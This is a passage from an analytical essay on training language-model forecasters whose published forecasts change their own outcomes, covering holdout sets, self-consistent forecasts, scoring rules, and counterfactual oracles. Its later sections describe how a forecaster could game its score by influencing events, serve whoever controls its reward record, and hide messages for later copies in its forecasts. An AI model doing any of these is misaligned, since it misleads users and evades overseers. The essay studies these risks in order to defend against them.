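Decision markets, where people forecast the results of several possible actions and a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one, have the same problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers, A and B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. So the expert has a reason to pretend that B is incompetent.

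Chen and colleagues propose choosing the action partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. This gives more weight to scores for unlikely actions, so the expert no longer gains by influencing which action is chosen. They prove that a scoring rule can make honest forecasting strictly better for the expert than any alternative if and only if every action has some chance of being taken.

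For forecasts, this means the developer could withhold 1% of those above 0.9, instead of none, and divide each withheld forecast's score by its chance of being withheld. The honest forecast of 0.7 then again has the lower expected penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.254 for the forecast of 0.91. But if the event doesn't happen, a withheld forecast of 0.91 gets a penalty of 0.83 divided by 0.01, or 83, and one update that large could damage the model. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, likewise note that small probabilities increase a forecaster's worst possible loss.

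Deciding on exemptions from the question alone, before the model answers, is safer because the model then can't get an exemption by making an alarming forecast. But the model never trains on exempt questions, and these are probably the ones where readers react most strongly. Chislett and colleagues describe a similar problem when patients volunteer for a holdout set. The volunteers don't represent everyone, so the retrained score may be less accurate for the missing groups.

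A developer could instead withhold a smaller share of urgent questions. If 32 of the day's 322 scorable questions are urgent, withholding 1% of the urgent ones gives one training example about every three days. Backtesting on past bank failures would supply more examples.

Withholding even 1% of forecasts may be too much if a missing forecast could lead to deaths. Chislett and colleagues argue that serious harm to patients may rule out a holdout set even if the patients consent. They also note that patients without a score can still have all the same treatments. Users of a forecasting service can look for forecasts elsewhere too, but this helps them less the more the service outperforms the alternatives.

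### The cost in training data

Withholding only a few forecasts lets users see most of them but slows training. Han and colleagues' FutureWorld gets usable answers to about 322 of its 500 daily questions. The table shows how long it would take to collect 10,000 training questions, roughly the number in Mantic's backtest, if the developer published every forecast it didn't withhold.

| Share withheld | Forecasts users lose per day | Scorable questions per day | Days to reach 10,000 |
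|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 16 | 621 |
| 10% | 50 | 32 | 311 |
| 25% | 125 | 80 | 124 |
| 50% | 250 | 161 | 62 |
| 100% (all sealed) | 500 | 322 | 31 |

If the developer withholds 10% of forecasts, users lose 50 a day, and 18 of those can't be used for training because their answers don't arrive on time. Collecting as much training data as Han and colleagues' models needed to improve would take 80 days instead of eight. Waiting longer for late answers or asking more questions would help. If the developer used all of the roughly 2,047 questions that pass FutureWorld's filters each day, withholding 10% would give about 132 scorable forecasts a day and reach 10,000 in 76 days.

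These delays apply only if all the training data comes from random withholding. A developer can also seal forecasts on questions that no user has asked, which deprives users of nothing, and use random withholding only for the questions that users do ask.

### Choosing the share

The share withheld doesn't affect which answer is best, since w only multiplies the expected reward. It does affect how soon the model improves and how many users go without a forecast. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out the best balance for medical risk scores. If n of N patients are in the holdout set, the total cost is

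k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n holdout patients. A larger holdout set leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one. If extra data help less and less, and a score trained on enough data is better than none, there is a single best size for the holdout set. When the score's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, that size grows with the square root of the population size N, so a larger population needs to hold out a smaller share of its patients.

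Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that doctors can make less likely by prescribing aspirin. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method of estimation put the best holdout set at 10,271 pregnancies (2.6%) and another put it at 13,313 (3.3%). The expected numbers of cases were 8,172 and 8,164, so the choice between the two sizes hardly mattered. They didn't have the original patient records, so they used synthetic data to estimate how fast the score would improve.

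The same formula works for forecasts, though the numbers below are invented. Suppose that going without a forecast costs a user d = 0.08 more, in units of Brier score, than getting one from a perfectly trained model. Suppose also that a model trained on n withheld questions is worse than the perfect one by A/n, with A = 20. The best number to withhold is then

n = √(AN/d).

| Scorable questions between updates (N) | Best number to withhold | Share |
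|---|---|---|
| 9,660 (30 days of FutureWorld) | 1,554 | 16% |
| 117,530 (one year) | 5,421 | 4.6% |
| 1,175,300 (one year at ten times the volume) | 17,141 | 1.5% |

A small service that updates its model every month should therefore withhold a much larger share of its forecasts than a large one that updates its model every year. The best share falls if the model has already learned a lot from backtesting. If that reduces A from 20 to 5, the best share for one year halves to 2.3%.

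In *Decision Selection Bias*, Robin Hanson, who first proposed decision markets, suggests a similar figure of 5% for organisations that use such markets to decide on policy changes. They would randomly reject 5% of the changes they were about to accept, because occasionally cancelling a good change does less harm than randomly adopting a bad one. Hanson doesn't derive the 5% figure.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the side of a larger holdout set. In the one-year example, withholding 3,000 questions too few raises the avoidable cost by about a third, while withholding 3,000 too many raises it by about 10%.

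They also warn against the shortcut of training on patients who received a score but no treatment, since those patients differ from the rest, partly because of the score. A forecasting developer who ran short of withheld questions might similarly add published forecasts that nobody seemed to act on. But the developer would be guessing which forecasts had no effect, and could end up rewarding the model for influencing an outcome.

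## Deciding what a published forecast should mean

A model that trains only on forecasts nobody read learns to give counterfactual forecasts, which predict what would happen if nobody read them and may stop being correct once people do. Publication makes no difference to tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, but it can greatly change the probability of a bank run or an epidemic. In those cases, the developer has to decide whether to publish the probability with or without the effect of publication.

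### When readers want the unread world

Some forecasts are warnings that people are supposed to act on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that change their outcomes, gives the example of a medical risk forecast, which is meant to help prevent the condition it predicts.

Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a complication if nobody reads the forecast, and doctors give a treatment that cuts the risk to 5% whenever the forecast is above 20%. The counterfactual forecast is 30%, the risk without treatment, which is what the doctors need to know. No forecast is self-consistent here, because any forecast above 20% lowers the risk to 5%, and any forecast up to 20% leaves it at 30%.

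The drawback is that the published forecasts will look inaccurate. Of 100 patients given a 30% forecast, only about five will have the complication, and an outsider might conclude that the model exaggerates. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on withheld forecasts, and label the published ones with something like "30% if nobody responds to this forecast".

A counterfactual forecast, which gives the chance of an event if no forecast is published, misleads people who can't prevent the event and need to know what will happen. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, but a front-page forecast of 20% frightens enough customers to raise the chance to 45%. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw needs to know that the chance is now 45%. The published forecasts in the experiment with 26 companies were also wrong because they didn't account for the effect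 of publication.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to counterfactual questions in general. Such a question asks how likely an event is, assuming that the person asking never learns the answer. But people ask because they intend to read the answer, so the assumption is false. If what they come to believe affects the outcome, the answer gives the event's probability for a situation other than the one they are in.

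This objection is strong in the depositor's case but weak in the doctor's. The doctor knows the assumption is false but still uses the answer to compare treating the patient with doing nothing. The depositor doesn't choose how everyone else responds, but is affected by the result.

### One bank with two stable answers

The obvious alternative is to publish a self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for their example of a newspaper that predicts bank runs:

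p(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The last term is zero when q is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is self-consistent. The other figures in the table follow from the formula.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.203 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
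| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the forecast produced. Starting from 0.5, it publishes 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually settles at 0.1. Starting from 0.7, it publishes 0.718, then 0.738, and settles at 0.9. The answer of 0.6 is unstable, because a forecast that starts slightly above or below it moves further away.

Both stable answers are honest, since each is correct once people have read it, but the choice between them affects how many banks suffer a run. If the newspaper covered 100 banks like this one, publishing 0.1 for each would lead to about ten runs, and publishing 0.9 would lead to about 90. The Brier score can't guide that choice, because both answers have the same expected loss.

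If the developer leaves the choice to repeated retraining, the result depends on where the model happens to start. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because the model isn't picking an answer to serve a goal. That seems right about the model, but its starting point is a poor basis for deciding whether a bank survives.

### What the score does with the choice

Under a proper scoring rule, the model gets its best expected score by publishing a probability of 1, which isn't one of the three self-consistent answers. That forecast overstates the probability of a run by about five percentage points and makes a run more likely than any of the self-consistent answers would.

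Even if the developer allowed only self-consistent answers, the score could still favour one of them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes/no question, the best-scoring self-consistent answer is always the lowest or the highest. The answers 0.1 and 0.9 tie only because of the numbers in this example. If the upper answer were 0.95, its expected loss would be 0.0475, compared with 0.09 for the lower answer, and the score would favour the forecast that makes a bank run likely.

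Their scoring rules for yes/no questions, which keep the best-scoring forecast close to a self-consistent one, don't remove this preference. An exponential rule like theirs scores honest forecasts higher towards one end of the scale, so it favours either the highest or the lowest answer, depending on how the developer sets it up. The rule also becomes extreme quickly. If influence is linear with b = 0.2, the rule must penalise a small misreport near 67% about 28 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50% to keep the error within one percentage point. At b = 0.5, the ratio is about 4,200.

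No such rule exists for more than two outcomes, and the errors can be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random forms of influence over five outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy cases, so they don't show how large the error would be for real questions.

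The way the software computes the update also affects which forecast the model learns to give. Training that treats each recorded outcome as fixed tends towards a self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods, which reinforce forecasts that scored well, instead lead to the best-scoring forecast. GRPO is one of these methods, although its group comparison gives it some protection.

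Another option is to change what the developer scores. In the earlier formula for the expected Brier loss, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), influence pays off through the second term. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring an estimate of the first term alone. If one published forecast applies to n independent cases, and the event happens in a share p̂ of them, the penalty is

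(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (q − p)², so only self-consistent forecasts have an expected penalty of zero. In the earlier example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the honest forecast of 0.5 now scores better than a forecast of 1, which has an expected penalty of 0.01.

The method requires n to be at least two, but a particular bank provides only one outcome this month, since it either suffers a run or doesn't. The method would suit a forecast such as a published default rate for a thousand similar loans, provided that one default doesn't cause others. It also gives all three self-consistent answers about the bank the same expected penalty of zero, so somebody still has to choose among them. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

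### Written rules for choosing

Bengio and colleagues make this choice in the design instead of leaving it to the model. They treat a released answer as an intervention, a change made to the world from outside, and not as evidence about the world. If a model were told that a well-informed forecaster had published a 90% chance of a bank run, it could reasonably infer that the bank was already in trouble. When the model instead computes what would happen if someone set the published number to 90%, its prediction of what depositors do next may change, but its estimate of last month's accounts should not.

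Software outside the model then looks for a number that the model would still give if that number were published. For the bank, the software could test every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and it would find matches at 10%, 60% and 90%. Explicit, auditable criteria determine which one to publish. According to Heitzig, the criteria that Bengio and colleagues offer include preferring the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that would presumably mean publishing 10%.

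If no answer is consistent, the software can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. In the earlier example, publishing 20% leaves the patient's risk at 30%, a mismatch of ten points, while publishing any higher number leads to treatment and a mismatch of more than 15 points. The software would therefore publish 20%, and the patient would go untreated. So a developer who used this rule would need to give avoiding predicted harm priority over consistency.

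Publishing 10% because it prevents a bank run still steers events, but the developer does so under a rule that others can inspect. Choosing 10% also relies on the model's estimate of how depositors will react. If readers learn that the newspaper always picks the calmest consistent answer, they may stop trusting it, and 10% may no longer be consistent.

The model can learn how people react to forecasts from past published ones, if the developer includes them as evidence in a later training run, as in the release schedule described earlier. Withheld forecasts don't help with this because nobody saw them. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small cases in which a prediction affects its outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

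### Reporting a range

Heitzig wants to stop forecasting systems from choosing among forecasts that would each prove accurate if published. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, although 0.8 is unstable. A system that picks one makes a decision about the company that the founder never asked it to make, and a capable system could learn to pick forecasts that lead to outcomes it favours.

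Heitzig's proposed remedy is to report a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, so the set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when they do. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system reports that one. This rule is fixed in advance, so the system does not choose what to report.

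The answer is simpler if the set has to be an interval. The interval runs from the event's probability when the system gives no answer to the stable answer that repeated publication would reach from there. If the bank in the table has a 30% chance of a run without a forecast, the system reports 10% to 30%. This holds if the event's probability changes smoothly with the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises, and if the effect of publishing a range always lies within the effects of publishing the single numbers in it.

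One end of the interval is therefore the counterfactual forecast, and randomly withholding forecasts is a good way to learn it. But a two-point error in that number can turn a mostly reassuring report into an alarming one. With a counterfactual forecast of 59%, the system would report 10% to 59%, while with 61% it would report 61% to 90%.

Heitzig also describes a wider version that includes every self-consistent answer. For the bank, it would run from 10% to 90%, which gives a depositor very little information. In a numerical version of the startup example, with a starting probability of 0.4 and no requirement to report an interval, the narrow set covered 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40, and left out the two optimistic answers. The wide set covered everything from 0.10 to 0.90. The designer, rather than the system, still has to choose between the two versions.

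Scoring sets properly is difficult, but training such a system doesn't require it. A model can learn to give a single probability for what would happen if the system reported a particular set, and a separate search can then find the set to publish. Training must not reward the model for which set the search finds. In practice, outcomes are observed only for the published report, so the model has to estimate how people would have reacted to all the others. Heitzig leaves this problem open.

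### A forecast for each response

A developer can often avoid the problem by publishing one forecast for each way that people might respond. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose that a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many infections, and that distancing always prevents them but they always happen without it. No single probability can then be correct, but the developer can correctly forecast many infections without distancing and few with it.

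A forecast conditional on a response works if it affects the outcome only through that response. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know nothing beyond the causal diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only under this condition. For example, forecasting a bank run both with and without central bank lending wouldn't be enough, because depositors could still react to the forecasts directly.

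Conditional forecasts also create the same incentive as the earlier example of the manager hiring a developer. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 25% chance, and an official picks whichever has the higher forecast. A truthful forecaster gets an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, because the official picks A. A forecaster who claims A has only a 20% chance gets an expected penalty of 0.1875, because the official picks B, which is easier to predict.

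Hudson's joint scoring rules remove this advantage by making forecasters compete. Two or more forecasters each give the probability of the outcome under every possible action. After the decision maker acts, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision towards a more predictable action raises all the forecasters' scores equally, so none of them gains from it.

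Suppose two forecasters advise the official, who takes the higher of their two forecasts for each policy. If both lie about A, the official picks B and the forecasters tie. But if one of them told the truth about A, the official would switch to A. The truthful forecaster would then have an expected penalty of 0.25 and the other 0.34, so the truthful one would win by 0.09. Exaggerating B's chances also fails, because the official would then pick B and the exaggeration would raise that forecaster's expected penalty.

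Hudson proves that whenever each forecaster is doing its best given the others' reports, the decision maker takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. The forecasters have no incentive to lie about the other actions, but also no strict incentive to be accurate. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves this result.

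The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two language models with different search results wouldn't meet this condition, and Hudson leaves looser versions of the assumption to future work. The decision maker also has to stick to the announced rule, and the list of actions has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order, so a forecaster could still influence the choice of dish.

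Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately let training reward the models for influencing that choice.

Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two differing predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward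 for it. These findings held when Hudson changed the decision rule, the scoring rule and the number of competitors.

GRPO already includes part of this mechanism. If the software doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, GRPO uses each rollout's score minus the group average. With K rollouts, multiplying that difference by K/(K − 1) gives the rollout's score minus the average of the others. To try joint scoring, a developer would mainly need to add the conditional forecasts and a decision rule.

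Nobody appears to have tried joint scoring, or the special scoring rules of Oesterheld and colleagues, on a language model that forecasts real events. Hudson names real-world data as a next step. Backtesting alone couldn't test these methods, because past decisions don't respond to new forecasts. The developer would need a simulated decision maker, or a real one willing to follow the rule.

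## Finding the influence that survives these measures

If a developer seals every training forecast, publishes only from a separate frozen checkpoint and confines the model's research to a stored archive, the forecast that earns the reward cannot directly affect the event. Other people's forecasts can still change the event, and so can an employee who reads the sealed forecasts or an official who controls the recorded answer. The model may also learn a habit in training that has no effect until people read its answers. Most of what follows rests on argument and small calculations with invented numbers, because almost nobody has run experiments on these routes of influence.

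### Other forecasters on the same question

Sealing a forecast about a bank run achieves less if four other companies publish theirs, because the published forecasts help shape the outcome against which the sealed one is scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider two oracles that predict the same quantity, F. Let E₁ be the event that the first oracle's answer stays hidden, and E₂ the event that the second's does. The first oracle learns E(F | E₁), but its users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. The rule against asking a second oracle keeps these two values equal, but a developer can impose it only on its own oracles.

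A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles* extends the worry to developers who have never spoken to each other. Each developer withholds some of its forecasts at random, independently of the others. When one developer's forecast is hidden, the others' usually aren't, so every model learns from outcomes that the others' published forecasts influenced. The commenter expects the models to end up making manipulative predictions. Another reader asked for a specific example and got only a sketch, in which a share price falls because everybody believes an oracle that predicted the fall.

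The earlier example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 can fill the gap. Assume that readers respond to the average of the published forecasts, that the event has an even chance if nobody publishes anything, and that each developer withholds 10% of its forecasts. Assume also that the models are equally good and can't see each other's answers before giving their own. With k other developers, all of their forecasts are hidden with probability 0.1ᵏ, and each model settles at the forecast q that satisfies

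q = 0.1ᵏ × 0.5 + (1 − 0.1ᵏ)(0.5 + 0.2q).

| Other developers | Chance that all their forecasts are hidden too | Forecast each model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.610 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.625 |

With separate draws, the models move from the counterfactual forecast of 0.5 almost all the way to the self-consistent one, 0.625. They stop short of 0.667, the best-scoring published forecast, because exaggerating a hidden forecast doesn't improve its score. So the commenter's fear looks overstated in this case. The models have learned to predict a world in which people read forecasts, which is what a depositor would want.

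The earlier bank with two stable answers is a worse case. With no forecast, it had a 30% chance of a run, and a published forecast of either 10% or 90% would prove correct. If five developers all start at 70%, each learns from hidden forecasts that the true figure is about 72%, then 74%, and they eventually reach about 90%. Together the models triple the bank's risk of a run, even though none was ever rewarded for influencing it. With only two developers, the same procedure ends at about 13%, because both forecasts are hidden often enough to move the models away from the high answer.

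The developers could fix this with a shared draw, combining a public random number with each event's name to decide whether to withhold their forecasts. They would then all withhold forecasts on the same events, and all five models in the bank example would learn to forecast 30%. But developers word their questions differently, so somebody would have to maintain a common list of events. Each developer would also be tempted to publish a forecast it had agreed to withhold, since a forecast is worth most when nobody else is offering one. Prediction markets can't take part, because they publish a price for as long as people trade.

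If the other forecasters won't cooperate, a developer can at least record what they had published by the time of each rollout and give it to the model as evidence. The model then learns what tends to happen when the others have published a forecast of 70%, which is a legitimate thing to learn. No single developer can remove the group's combined effect on the event.

Hudson includes economic competition among the pressures that could favour forecasters that influence events, even if nobody trains them to. A company whose published forecasts partly cause the events they predict will have a better public record, and customers who choose by that record will reward it. Comparing companies on withheld forecasts would remove much of this advantage, but only if they all withhold forecasts on the same events.

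### A published checkpoint from the same family

A developer who follows the release schedule described earlier publishes one checkpoint while training another copy that comes from the same weights. The two will often give similar answers, so the copy in training is scored on outcomes that the published checkpoint helped to cause.

In the earlier example, the published checkpoint's forecast of 1 makes the event 90% likely. A sealed forecast of 1 then has an expected penalty of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a sealed forecast of 0.5. Someone reading the training logs would see that the update favours extreme answers and might conclude that it rewards influence.

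Training doesn't directly reward the influence, because the sealed rollout did nothing to make the event likely. The best sealed answer is 0.9, slightly less extreme than the published forecast of 1. If the developer then releases the new checkpoint, it announces 0.9, which gives the event a probability of 0.82. The next two releases announce 0.82 and 0.756, and after 12 releases the forecast is about 0.53, close to the self-consistent 0.5. The influence therefore carries over from one release to the next but weakens each time. This assumes that every run fully learns the best answer. The training signal toward that answer is weak but learnable, because rollouts in one group share an outcome, which cancels much of the luck. About 36 such questions are enough to shrink the noise to the size of the gap between answering 1 and answering 0.9.

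For the bank with two stable answers, the influence doesn't fade. If the published checkpoint's forecast is 90%, the copy in training correctly learns to predict 90%, and so does every later release.

The resemblance between models in a family could still reward influence in two ways. First, comparing whole model families by their sealed scores favours a family whose published member makes events predictable, as the earlier discussion of published rollouts showed. Second, a model might treat its published relative's answer as tied to its own, reasoning that if it answers 1, the published checkpoint has probably answered 1 too.

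How strong would that tie have to be? Let c be the chance, in the model's estimate, that the published checkpoint gave the same answer, and suppose that otherwise it gave 0.5. If the model answers 0.5 + d, its expected penalty is

0.25 + d²(1 − 1.6c).

By the model's estimate, exaggerating lowers the expected penalty only if c is above 0.625. At c = 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.14 for answering 1 and 0.25 for answering 0.5. At c = 0.5, the expected penalty for answering 1 rises to 0.30. Two checkpoints a month apart could easily agree nine times in ten, so c could plausibly exceed 0.625. GRPO works against this reasoning because it compares rollouts that all face the same published forecast, but it has this effect only on questions where the rollouts differ.

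If the developer shows the trained copy what its relative published, the copy no longer needs to guess this from its own answer. The developer could instead leave the published checkpoint's questions out of training, although those are the questions users care about. Neither step works for relatives at other companies. Three of the pipelines described earlier started from Qwen models, and developers who start with the same open weights may get forecasters that make the same mistakes, without knowing what the others have published.

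### Staff who see sealed forecasts

An employee who can see sealed forecasts can use them in any way the public could use published ones, and may have better reasons to believe them. The most likely use is probably trading. An employee who bets on a sealed forecast moves the market price, other traders respond, and in later rollouts the model may treat the new price as independent evidence.

Leaks do little harm to training if they are unrelated to what the forecast says. Suppose any sealed forecast has a 2% chance of reaching the public, and a public forecast has a strong influence, b = 0.8. The average influence is then only 0.016. For an event with a 70% chance, the best-scoring forecast rises to about 70.3%, a bias much smaller than ordinary forecasting errors.

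The danger is much greater if the forecast's value determines whether people look at it. Suppose a dashboard alerts staff whenever any rollout gives more than 94%, so that someone can check for a malfunction. On one question, three rollouts answer 0.5 and a fourth answers 0.95. If nobody sees the alert, the event has an even chance, and the fourth rollout's expected score is 0.15 below the group's average. If an employee sees the alert and their reaction makes the event 90% likely, the fourth rollout's expected score is 0.12 above the average. The alert thus makes a false alarm the highest-scoring answer in the group, and comparing rollouts within the group doesn't prevent this, because one rollout changed the event on its own.

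A developer might want this kind of alert for forecasts of disasters. It could remove these questions from training beforehand, judging by the question alone, and let staff read every forecast on them. For other questions, staff who need to inspect rollouts can read a random sample, and the developer then drops the sampled questions from training before the outcomes are known. Dropping only the questions that somebody looked at is less safe, because people look at striking forecasts and the model would never be corrected for those.

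Access logs and trading bans narrow this route further. An employee could still remember a number and mention it at dinner undetected, but such a casual leak is much closer to the 2% case than to the dashboard.

### Forecasts that come back as evidence

The model also encounters its own published forecasts in what other people write. For example, a newspaper reports that a well-known AI gives a bank a 70% chance of failing, other outlets repeat it, and the model finds the articles during the next day's rollout.

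The simplest resulting error is counting one opinion several times. Suppose the model starts from even odds and the evidence justifies 70%. If it treats a news report of its own forecast as a second, independent source that is just as informative, the odds go from 7:3 to 49:9, and the forecast rises to 84%. Counting the same opinion a third time raises it to 93%. Scoring would correct this error in live training, where overconfident forecasts score worse. A backtest on news from before the model was published can't correct it, because that news contains no reports of the model's own forecasts.

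Later models may also learn from articles that overstate how accurate AI forecasts are. Suppose a model publishes a hundred forecasts of 70%, and 70 of the events happen. If journalists write about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers see 35 successes and 3 failures, a success rate of 92%. Even if nobody trains a later base model on the live scores, it could learn part of the record from these articles and come to trust published AI forecasts far more than it should.

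When an article repeats a forecast, the design by Bengio and colleagues records it as a "communication act". The dataset would include the fact that a certain newspaper reported a forecast of 70% on 3 March, and the model would have to estimate separately, from everything else, whether 70% was right. An ordinary pipeline could do roughly the same by matching articles against the log of published forecasts, then either noting where the number came from or removing the passage.

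Matching catches quotations but misses a column by an analyst who read the forecast, agreed with it and wrote about the bank's troubles without mentioning any AI. Fixing the dataset for each run removes the reward for shaping such material, but errors can still build up from one model to the next. This happens more easily on questions where the model's forecasts are a large part of the available writing.

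### Whoever controls the recorded answer

A sealed forecast is scored against a record, and whoever runs the website that holds the record can affect the score. Wei Dai calls an extreme version of this problem "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". An oracle might predict that a hostile party, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, will take control of its reward signal, and give answers that benefit that party at the expense of the oracle's users.

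A milder version needs no hostile intent towards the model. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and there is a 20% chance that an official with a stake in the outcome will record a Yes whether or not it happens. The best-scoring forecast is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2, or 44%. That forecast correctly predicts the record, but it is 14 percentage points too high for a user who wanted to know about the event.

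Such an official can't read sealed forecasts, so they can favour an outcome but can't favour particular forecasts or bargain with the model. This protection ends if the official can also alter the scoring program, because they could then give full marks to every forecast above 0.9, whatever happened. So the people who can alter the scoring program and those who can alter the record should be different people, preferably in different organisations.

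Developers can also store each answer the first time it appears and require a second source to confirm it. Two sources help less if one copies from the other, which is common for news and sports results. Dropping questions on which the sources disagree would gradually remove disputed elections and broken ceasefires from the training data, so it would be better to have a person settle those questions without seeing the forecasts.

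Questions that take a long time to resolve are the most exposed, because control over a record has more time to pass to someone else in a year than in a day. Recursive forecasting, which scores forecasts against later forecasts, doesn't avoid this, because the last forecast in the chain is still scored against the same record.

### Habits that only show after release

All the routes so far involve outcomes used to score the model. Hudson raises the possibility that a model trained only on historical data could still use its influence after release, when it knows it has some.

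Training on settled events can't rule this out, because several different forecasting habits produce the same answers on those events. The table compares three of these habits on an event that has a 50% chance of happening if nobody reads a forecast, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 if people do.

| What the model has learned to report | Answer in a backtest | Answer when people will read it |
|---|---|---|
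| The event's probability if nobody reads the forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The event's probability after people read the forecast | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Whichever number would get the best expected score | 0.5 | 0.667 |

All three models get identical rewards throughout training, so no amount of backtesting or sealed live training can distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on what the base model had already learned and which habit is easiest to learn. The third habit could occur even in a model that has never been scored on a published forecast. A model that has learned, over thousands of questions, to work out which number will score best could keep doing so after release, when its forecasts are no longer scored.

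Two measures narrow the gap. With random withholding, the model gives the answers that earn rewards and the answers that people read in the same situation, so even a model with the third habit would answer 0.5 if it understood the rule. Alternatively, outside software can choose the published number by a written rule, as Bengio and colleagues propose. The model could still distort its answers about what publishing each number would cause, and the developer can check those answers only for the number that was published.

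### Whether a model could care about more than one question

The third habit applies to only one question at a time. A model that optimized for its scores on later questions would be more worrying, because it could publish a forecast today that makes next month's events easier to predict. Commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles* argue at length about whether ordinary training could produce such a model.

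The case against a model learning to trade accuracy now for easier questions later starts with gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes the change that would have improved the score on the current question. A model that made this trade would score worse on the current question, so the update would weaken the tendency. One commenter adds that a model probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it optimises, so training could gradually reduce that horizon to the current question. Another says that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within a single episode, which here means a single question.

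The case for it is consistent with most of this, but concerns how the finished model will behave outside the conditions of training. In reinforcement learning, a model often has to weigh rewards a few steps ahead within an episode. Training doesn't count rewards after the episode ends, but the model may not have learned to ignore them. A commenter thinks the model would naturally generalise to caring about later rewards too, especially if episodes aren't cleanly separated, as when actions in one affect the next. Models that care about the long run might also be simpler, or easier for training to find. The commenter distinguishes this from methods that copy the best performers across episodes, which directly reward caring about the long run.

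The first side replies that a forecaster scored once per question doesn't need to look ahead, so the developer can set the weight on later steps to zero. This reply is good for a model that reads a fixed prompt and gives a number, but weaker for a research agent, whose early searches become useful only several steps later. Episodes are hard to separate for forecasters too, since a forecast published on Monday can appear in Tuesday's search results.

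The optimistic argument also has a gap that matters for sealed training in particular. A training update weakens a model's preference for later rewards only if that preference lowers its reward on the current question. On a sealed or resolved question, no forecast can make later questions easier, so a farsighted model gives the same answers as a shortsighted one and gets the same rewards. Sealing therefore removes both the reward for influencing later events and the occasions on which training would have penalized the attempt. If the base model learned to value later rewards from earlier training on long tasks, forecasting practice on sealed questions will probably leave that preference in place.

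One commenter thinks that even a strictly shortsighted model could misbehave. If it can't tell which of many running copies it is, it might try to bring about many copies that are certain to score well, so that it is probably one of them. The commenter agrees that ordinary training would penalise this wherever it appeared. The concern also seems remote for a model that can only search an archive and report a number.

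Armstrong and O'Rourke show why the horizon matters even if each answer is harmless. Their second design, an oracle restricted to a list of safe answers, depends on the oracle maximizing only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually safe but dangerous together. They warn of a similar risk when a question with 1,024 possible answers is split between two oracles that can each send only five bits, and the first oracle's reward can't be settled before the second one runs.

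A model's published forecasts could carry a message. A whole percentage from 0 to 100 holds about 6.7 bits, so 500 forecasts a day could hold about 3,300 bits, enough for roughly 400 characters. A reader would have to know how to decode the message, and most of those digits can't be varied without hurting accuracy. Still, a later copy of the same model is a plausible reader. Removing the model's old forecasts from its search results, and giving it no memory from one question to the next, removes the easiest way for copies to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues similarly require a predictor that stores nothing between queries, partly for this reason. These measures wouldn't prevent copies that reason alike from acting alike without any message.

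### Models that think about their own training

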